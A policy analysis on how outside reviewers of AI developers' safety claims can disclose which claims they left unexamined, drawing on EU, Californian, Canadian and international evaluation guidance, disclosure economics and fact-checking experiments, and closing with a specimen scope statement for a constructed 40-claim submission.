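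Uncertainty matters for a similar reason. ISED gives the example of a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly. The 95% confidence interval for that score is 74% to 89%. If a second model scored 87, the intervals would overlap and the difference could be due to chance. Even if every answer had been graded correctly, the test would be too small to support a developer's claim that its new model was no more capable than the old one.

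ISED also advises evaluators to disclose how far people checked any automated scoring. This comes close to stating the depth of an examination, which METR's ratings tables leave out. An evaluator following the advice might report that software graded all 5,000 answers and that two biologists rechecked 200 of them. Readers would then know that the other 4,800 grades came from software alone.

Like the Frontier Model Forum, ISED suggests sharing more with trusted bodies than with the public. It adds that the developer might need a full account of any weakness to fix it. Where evaluators can't publish a dataset about weapons, they can explain how they created and validated it, and perhaps add harmless invented examples.

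#### Best practice from an international network

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science has ten members, including the EU, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. In July 2026 it published its *Best Practice* for outside evaluators who use automated tests. The network tells them to define what they are measuring, specify the scope, and "acknowledge any excluded aspects".

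The exclusions concern the thing being measured, so this is not a requirement to name unexamined claims. An evaluator testing "graduate-level science", for example, might acknowledge that the questions cover physics and biology but not chemistry. The evaluator would not have to identify the statements in the developer's system card that the test doesn't address.

The document also doesn't cover attacks on safeguards, trials that measure how much a model helps people, tests of how a model tends to behave, or the interpretation of results. It says that many of its practices suit tests of AI agents, but that those tests raise further problems. Of the five biology claims ranked earlier, the benchmark score fits the guidance best. The guidance doesn't cover the trial result, its grading rubric or the claim about filters.

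The network's advice on record-keeping would help reviewers detect selective reporting. It says evaluators should record which settings they tried, which they discarded, and why they chose the final ones, and should keep full logs of the model's answers and of any AI system that graded them. The network also treats preregistration as best practice, which here means agreeing on the experiments and drafting the report before gaining access to the model. If an evaluator preregistered eight tests and published five, readers could notice the missing three and ask about them, provided that the original plan was public.

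The network does not tell evaluators with limited resources which of its many steps to prioritise. It calls this an open question.

### What published reports leave out

Published reports have often fallen short of such guidance. In *Audit Cards*, Staufer, Yang and colleagues (2025) proposed nine standard elements to report with any evaluation, based on 25 earlier papers and interviews with ten experts. They scored 20 reports on advanced AI systems, published between 2023 and early 2025, giving each element 0 if it was missing, 1 if it was covered minimally and 2 if it was covered comprehensively. They also checked which elements appeared in 21 laws, voluntary standards and company policies.

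| Element | Average score of 20 reports (0 to 2) | Frameworks covering it, out of 21 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Limitations | 1.30 | 10 |
| What the evaluators tested | 1.25 | 15 |
| How they tested it | 1.15 | 13 |
| Reasons for their choices | 1.10 | 11 |
| Review of the work, and ways to correct it | 1.10 | 16 |
| Who the evaluators were | 0.75 | 11 |
| Assumptions | 0.56 | 7 |
| Access and resources | 0.35 | 2 |
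| Selection, payment and conflicts of interest | 0.15 | 8 |

These reports usually described what the evaluators did, but not the conditions they worked under. Only seven of the 20 reports gave any information about access, computing resources or time, and none of the seven received full marks. Only three gave any information about how the developer had selected or paid people, and those three mostly described the people hired as a human comparison group, not the evaluators.

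None of the reports stated what would make its findings out of date, such as further training of the model. Without that information, a reader may apply a result to a later version that nobody tested.

Outside evaluators did only slightly better than developers. The seven reports from METR, Apollo Research and the British and American government institutes averaged about 0.98 across all nine elements, while the other 13 averaged about 0.80. All seven outside reports scored zero on selection, payment and conflicts of interest.

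The sample is small and getting old, and the scoring is coarse. METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports would probably score much higher, because they described METR's evidence, its contract terms and Anthropic's right to veto publication.

The scores measure openness, not quality, so an evaluator gains nothing by hiding a gap. If evaluators disclosed that their report had no independent review and explained why, the report would get full marks for that element. SecureBio's disclosure of its four-day window would also count in its favour, even though the short window made the work weaker.

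Staufer and colleagues credited the EU with all nine elements, but they scored the AI Act together with the third draft of the Code. The final Code still requires developers to explain why they chose their evaluators and to describe the access those evaluators had, which covers much of what the 20 reports most often left out. But developers send this information to the AI Office, so it may not improve what the public can read.

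### How financial auditors report a gap

The auditing standard ISA 705 requires financial auditors to qualify or withhold their opinion when important evidence is missing. A reader who sees an ordinary opinion can therefore infer that the auditor thought the evidence was sufficient, even though auditors don't list every invoice they left unchecked.

AI guidance does not require evaluators to state gaps in their evidence as part of their conclusion. An evaluator can write "we did not see how the developer elicited the model's capabilities" in a limitations section and still write on the first page that the model poses little risk. Both statements may be accurate, and the report would meet ISED's minimum. An auditor following ISA 705 would have to state the exception in the conclusion itself, where someone who read only the first page would see it.

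The financial approach works partly because readers know what a set of accounts normally contains, so when they see an exception for "inventory", they know which part to distrust. AI developers' claims don't follow a standard layout, so an exception for "elicitation" might leave readers unsure whether it affects one test or all of them.

### The rules applied to 40 claims

The table compares what each set of rules requires or recommends. The first three rows concern developers, and the last three concern whoever writes the evaluation report.

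| Rule or guidance | Who reports | To whom | Is the scope of outside work stated? | Are unexamined claims listed? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU Code, Model Report | Developers that signed | European AI Office | Partly: access, resources and any available reports | No |
| EU Code, public summary | Developers that signed | The public, where necessary to assess or reduce risk | Not required | No |
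| California's SB 53 | Large developers | The public | Partly: the extent of evaluators' involvement | No |
| Canadian guidance (voluntary) | Evaluators | Different detail for the public, trusted bodies and developers | Yes: purpose, method, model version and limits | No |
| International best practice (voluntary) | Outside evaluators | Not specified | Yes: what each test covers and excludes | No |
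| Audit cards (a proposal) | Authors of evaluation reports | Left open | Yes: what was tested, with what access, and its limits | No |

Suppose the reviewer of the constructed submission examined all eight load-bearing claims and two others drawn at random. Under SB 53, the developer might write that an outside team had reviewed parts of its risk assessment over 20 business days. In the EU, the AI Office would also receive a description of the team's access and any report the reviewer wrote. If the reviewer also followed the Canadian guidance, the report would explain how the team carried out each of its ten checks and how uncertain the results were. The developer and reviewer could do all of this without naming any of the 30 claims the team didn't examine.

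The EU Code and SB 53 ask developers for descriptions, results and summaries, not a numbered list of claims. A reader who tried to work out the 30 by crossing off the developer's claims that the reviewer described would have to decide where one claim ends and the next begins. Two careful readers could easily end up with different lists. Any rule that required reviewers to name unexamined claims would therefore need to require developers to submit a list of claims first.

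## Whether every unexamined claim should be named

Suppose the developer does submit a numbered list of its 40 claims, and the reviewer examines the eight that the developer's conclusion depends on and two others. The reviewer then knows which 30 claims nobody checked, and has four main ways to report them. The table shows what the public would learn from each about one of the 30, the claim that the biology trial's grading rubric covers the steps at which novices usually fail.

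| Option | What the public could read |
| --- | --- |
| Complete public list | "Claim 5, on the grading rubric: we read the developer's account but did not check it" |
| Public summary by category | "We examined none of the eight claims about test design" |
| Complete list for a regulator or the developer's board only | "We examined 10 of the 40 claims, and the regulator has the full list" |
| No statement | Nothing about the rubric |

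### The case for each option

With a complete public list of unexamined claims, a hospital that wants to use the model could look up the two claims it cares about, and a journalist could see whether the developer's announcement relies on anything the reviewer never checked. If one firm's lists showed that it never examined elicitation for any client, outsiders could also ask why. Writing 40 lines at ten minutes each would take less than seven hours, in a review of 60 person-days.

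A summary of unexamined claims by category is easier to use than a full list. Few people will read 30 lines about claims nobody checked, but most would notice a statement that the reviewer examined no claims about test design. A summary also reveals little to attackers or competitors. However, a category can hide one important claim among several trivial ones.

A confidential list gives the full detail to people who can act on it. A regulator can ask for more records, and a board can delay a release or pay for another check. A regulator that received lists from several developers might also notice that none of their reviewers examine test design. But regulators have limited staff, and a board has its own reasons to want the release to go ahead. The public would still not know which claims the reviewer had checked.

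The case for not naming unexamined claims is stronger than it looks. The report already describes ten checks, and a reviewer who had also examined the rubric would have good reason to mention it. A careful reader can therefore infer that the reviewer did no other checks. Two economists formalized this kind of argument in 1981.

### When silence is bad news

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) describes a seller with a box of apples. Buyers can see that the box holds between 0 and 100 apples, and they know the seller has counted them. The seller can't lie but can be vague. If the seller says "at least six", buyers conclude that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said "at least seven" and charged more. If the seller says nothing, buyers conclude the box is empty. The seller therefore does best by stating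 the true number, even if no law requires it.

Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reaches the same result for a salesman who has several pieces of data about a product and chooses which to show. The buyer assumes that anything missing is very unfavourable, so the salesman shows everything.

Similarly, a developer whose claim had passed an outside check would want to advertise that, so a sceptical reader would assume that its other claims were unchecked or had failed. Reviewers don't sell the model, but they benefit from looking thorough, so readers could draw similar conclusions about claims a review doesn't mention.

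The argument needs several conditions, and AI reviews meet few of them.

Someone must be able to verify the statements easily. Grossman contrasts the weight of a diamond, which is easy to check, with a doctor's statement that "I am the best ulcer doctor in the world". A reviewer's statement that "we looked closely at the safeguards" is similarly hard to check. Disclosing a check must also have almost no downside. A reviewer may stay silent about a check to protect a security detail, and readers can't tell whether the check was done.

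Readers must also know that there is something to disclose. In an example from *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty*, a seller's tests are sometimes inconclusive, and only the seller knows when. The seller announces good results and stays silent about bad ones, and buyers can't tell whether silence means a bad result or an inconclusive one. Suppose half of a developer's tests give good results, 30% give bad ones and 20% are inconclusive. If the developer reports only the good results, 60% of the unreported tests gave bad results and 40% were inconclusive. Even a rational reader can't tell which kind an unreported test was, so the developer gains by hiding a bad result.

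In Milgrom's model, the buyer can detect when the salesman is withholding something, and in Grossman's, buyers can at least see the size of the box. Without a numbered list of claims, readers of AI reviews usually can't tell whether any claims were left out or how many there were in total, so publishing even the total would help a very sceptical reader.

Finally, readers must be able to take everything in. Milgrom also considers a buyer who can absorb only a few of the salesman's observations. In one equilibrium, the salesman reports only the most favourable ones. The buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst one reported, so he isn't fooled, but he learns less. A developer could similarly fill a two-page announcement with accurate statements of the claims that a reviewer confirmed.

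### Whether people are sceptical enough

Even if all of these conditions held, readers would still have to draw the right conclusion from silence. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested whether people do this in a simple game, in which a sender had private information and chose whether to disclose it to a receiver.

Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information, whereas the theory predicts that they would disclose nearly everything. How much they withheld was strongly related to how they expected receivers to act, and those expectations were accurate on average. Many receivers were not sceptical enough about withheld information, at least without repeated feedback.

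The condition about feedback matters for AI reviews because someone who trusts an unexamined claim about a biology trial may never find out whether it was true, whereas a buyer can open a box of apples and learn from the mistake. Experts would probably do better than the players in a simple game, because they know how little time reviewers have, but they rarely get the feedback that would correct them if they trusted too much. METR's experts, for example, learned of the error in Anthropic's summary of its staff survey only when they reviewed the survey a second time.

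### Warnings that make other claims look better

Reviewers who report only the problems they found may also make everything else look sounder. Pennycook, Bear and colleagues studied this effect with news headlines in *The Implied Truth Effect* (2020). In their first study, 5,271 Americans recruited online rated the accuracy of 12 true and 12 false headlines. One group saw no labels, while the other saw the warning "Disputed by 3rd Party Fact-Checkers" on six of the false headlines.

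On a scale from 0 to 1, the warning lowered the average rating of false headlines from 0.220 to 0.187. But the average rating of false headlines without a warning rose to 0.229, and that of true headlines rose from 0.530 to 0.542. These effects are very small, perhaps because many people did not notice the warning. Of the people the researchers asked, 21.5% thought fact-checkers had verified the headlines that had no warning.

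The second study used a more obvious label, the word "FALSE" in red across the picture. The 1,568 participants all had social media accounts and were willing to share political content. Each saw 16 true and 16 false headlines and said whether they would consider sharing them. One group saw no labels, another saw "FALSE" on 12 of the false headlines, and a third also saw "TRUE" on 12 of the true ones.

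| Headlines | No labels | "FALSE" labels only | "FALSE" and "TRUE" labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| False, with a label | n/a | 16.1% | 13.7% |
| False, without a label | 29.8% | 36.2% | 26.9% |
| True, with a label | n/a | n/a | 46.0% |
| True, without a label | 40.9% | 44.5% | 35.2% |

Using only warnings made people more willing to share false headlines that had no label. Adding "TRUE" labels removed this effect, because participants could see that unlabelled headlines were unchecked. The share who thought fact-checkers had verified the unlabelled headlines fell from 38.3% to 16.0%.

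However, the extra labels also reduced people's willingness to share unlabelled true headlines from about 41% to 35%. Half of the unlabelled headlines in this group were true, the same proportion as in the group without labels, so participants had no good reason to trust them less. Pennycook and colleagues suggest that things other than accuracy affect what people share. For example, people might have avoided unlabelled headlines for fear of looking foolish in front of friends.

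### Applying the headline experiments to AI reviews

Pennycook and colleagues show mathematically that even a perfectly rational reader should trust a headline slightly more if it has no warning. The same calculation works for claims. Suppose that each of the 40 claims has a 90% chance of being true, that the reviewer examines ten at random, and that scrutiny finds 80% of errors and raises no false alarms. The reviewer publishes only the errors. The right level of trust in a claim that the reviewer did not criticise then depends on what the reader knows:

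| What the reader knows about the claim | Chance that it is true |
| --- | --- |
| The reviewer examined it | 98% |
| The reviewer examined 10 of the 40, and this may be one of them | 92% |
| The reviewer did not examine it | 90% |

The harm occurs when readers assume the reviewer examined every claim. They would expect fewer than one false claim among the 30 unexamined ones, when the true average is three.

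The participants in the second study had more reason to make this mistake than readers of the constructed review would. The researchers told them that fact-checkers had looked at 75% of the headlines, so about 12 of the 20 unlabelled ones in the "FALSE" group had passed a check. If two of the ten claims examined in the constructed review failed, only eight of the other 38 claims would have passed a check.

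Two differences between the experiments and AI safety reviews make the effect less worrying for AI. Participants judged isolated political headlines, while someone reading a safety review has time to read its methods. Reviewers also usually report what they agree with as well as what they dispute, which resembles using both labels. But an approving label can be ambiguous, as METR's "Sufficient" is. And many people learn about a review from a headline or a company announcement, so they are probably more like the participants than expert readers are.

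Pennycook and colleagues also warn that labelling obvious falsehoods could make subtler misinformation look more accurate. Similarly, if a reviewer of an AI safety evaluation corrects three miscalculated scores, readers may then trust the test design even though nobody examined it.

### Helping the next reviewer

Later reviewers need to know which claims remain unexamined, even if ordinary readers never look at the list. Four reviewers who in turn each examine ten of the same 40 claims can cover all of them if each sees the earlier lists. If each instead picks ten at random without knowing what the others examined, about 13 claims will on average remain unexamined.

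Even a partial record of which claims went unexamined would save the next reviewer from repeating work by accident. Reviewers would still recheck some examined claims, because developers change their models and claims, every reviewer will want to check some of the claims that the main conclusions depend on, and a developer could prepare for a reviewer who always picked unexamined ones. Avoiding repeated work is a reason to share the record with reviewers, but it doesn't by itself require publishing it.

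### Objections to a public list

Naming a claim could reveal something confidential. For example, the entry "Filters block questions about this particular technique: not examined" might reveal which technique worries the developer. The reviewer can instead publish the claim's number and kind without its wording, such as "Claim 9, a biology safeguard: only read". The developer could publish a hash of the full list when it submits its claims, so that it can later prove it hasn't replaced claim 9 with an easier one.

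An attacker might use a list of unchecked safeguards to decide where to start. This risk is minor for a public product, which anyone can already probe, but more serious for internal defences, such as those that protect a model from theft. The reviewer could delay publishing the entries on internal defences for a fixed period while someone checks them.

Delaying the list of unexamined claims also does harm, though. Pennycook and colleagues cite a leaked email indicating that Facebook took over three days to label a story after fact-checkers had disputed it, and the story circulated without a warning in the meantime. If the list appears three months after the review, most readers will already have decided what the review proved. The regulator should therefore get the complete list immediately.

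Naming every unexamined claim could also show developers which claims reviewers tend to skip, and developers may then take less care over them. The developer under review already knows most of what reviewers skip, but its rivals would learn more from a public list. Here too, checking claims at random is a better defence than keeping the list secret.

The objection that naming unexamined claims will make sound ones look doubtful has some experimental support from how people treated true headlines without labels. The best reply is to give the reason for each omission. Readers have no cause to suspect a claim because reviewers did not draw it, but they may have cause if the developer withheld the records. Nobody knows whether giving reasons would be enough, because the labels in the experiment gave none for individual headlines. Claims that someone has checked also deserve somewhat more trust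 than unchecked ones, because they have more support.

A long list could also bury the main findings. Forty claims fit on a page, but a real system card might contain hundreds. Reviewers should assume, as Milgrom's salesman does, that readers will take in only a few points, and should choose the most serious problems and gaps. The complete list can go in an appendix.

These objections are mostly about how to word, time and arrange the list, and none of them is a good reason to say nothing. A sensible default is to publish a complete list without the sensitive wording and give the full version to a regulator and later reviewers. If there are hundreds of claims, a summary by category is a reasonable substitute, provided it names every unexamined claim that the evaluation's conclusions depend on. The choice between the two is fairly close, and no experiment described here compared them. The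 main advantages of the full list are that it takes little work and that other people can check it.

### A specimen scope statement

The following statement is for the constructed submission. It assumes that the conclusion in each area depends on the main test result and the elicitation behind it. It also includes a refusal, to show how a reviewer could report one.

> The developer submitted 40 claims and fixed their wording before we chose which to examine. Three of us worked for 20 business days. We examined the eight claims on which the overall conclusion depends, and two that we drew at random from the other 32. We did not examine the remaining 30. For claim 5, we compared the biology trial's results with its score sheets but had no time to repeat the trial. We also did not check whether its grading rubric covers the steps at which novices usually fail. If it doesn't, the trial is weak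 evidence that the model gives novices no serious help. We also drew claim 30 at random, but the developer withheld the records without giving a reason, so we drew claim 39 to replace it. Our conclusion does not rely on claim 30.

In the table, "tested" means the reviewer retested the claim, "records" means they checked it against the underlying records, "read" means they only read the developer's account, and "none" means they did not consider it. The letters give the reasons.

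| Kind of claim | Biological weapons | Cyberattacks | Automated AI research | Unintended behaviour |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Main test result | 1: records (a) | 11: tested (a) | 21: tested (a) | 31: records (a) |
| Second test result | 2: read (c) | 12: read (c) | 22: read (c) | 32: read (c) |
| Third test result | 3: read (c) | 13: records (b) | 23: read (c) | 33: read (c) |
| Minor test result | 4: none (f) | 14: none (f) | 24: none (f) | 34: none (f) |
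| Design of the main test | 5: read (d) | 15: read (c) | 25: read (c) | 35: read (c) |
| Design of the other tests | 6: read (c) | 16: read (c) | 26: read (c) | 36: read (c) |
| Elicitation in the main test | 7: records (a) | 17: tested (a) | 27: records (a) | 37: records (a) |
| Elicitation in the other tests | 8: read (c) | 18: read (c) | 28: read (c) | 38: read (c) |
| Main safeguard | 9: read (c) | 19: read (c) | 29: read (c) | 39: tested (b) |
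| Backup safeguard | 10: read (c) | 20: read (c) | 30: read (e) | 40: read (c) |

- **a:** The overall conclusion depends on this claim.
- **b:** We drew this claim at random.
- **c:** We did not draw this claim, and read it only for background.
- **d:** We did not draw this claim. We considered adding it, but a full check would have taken eight person-days that we did not have.
- **e:** We drew this claim, but the developer withheld the records.
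- **f:** We did not draw this claim, and none of the developer's conclusions depends on it.
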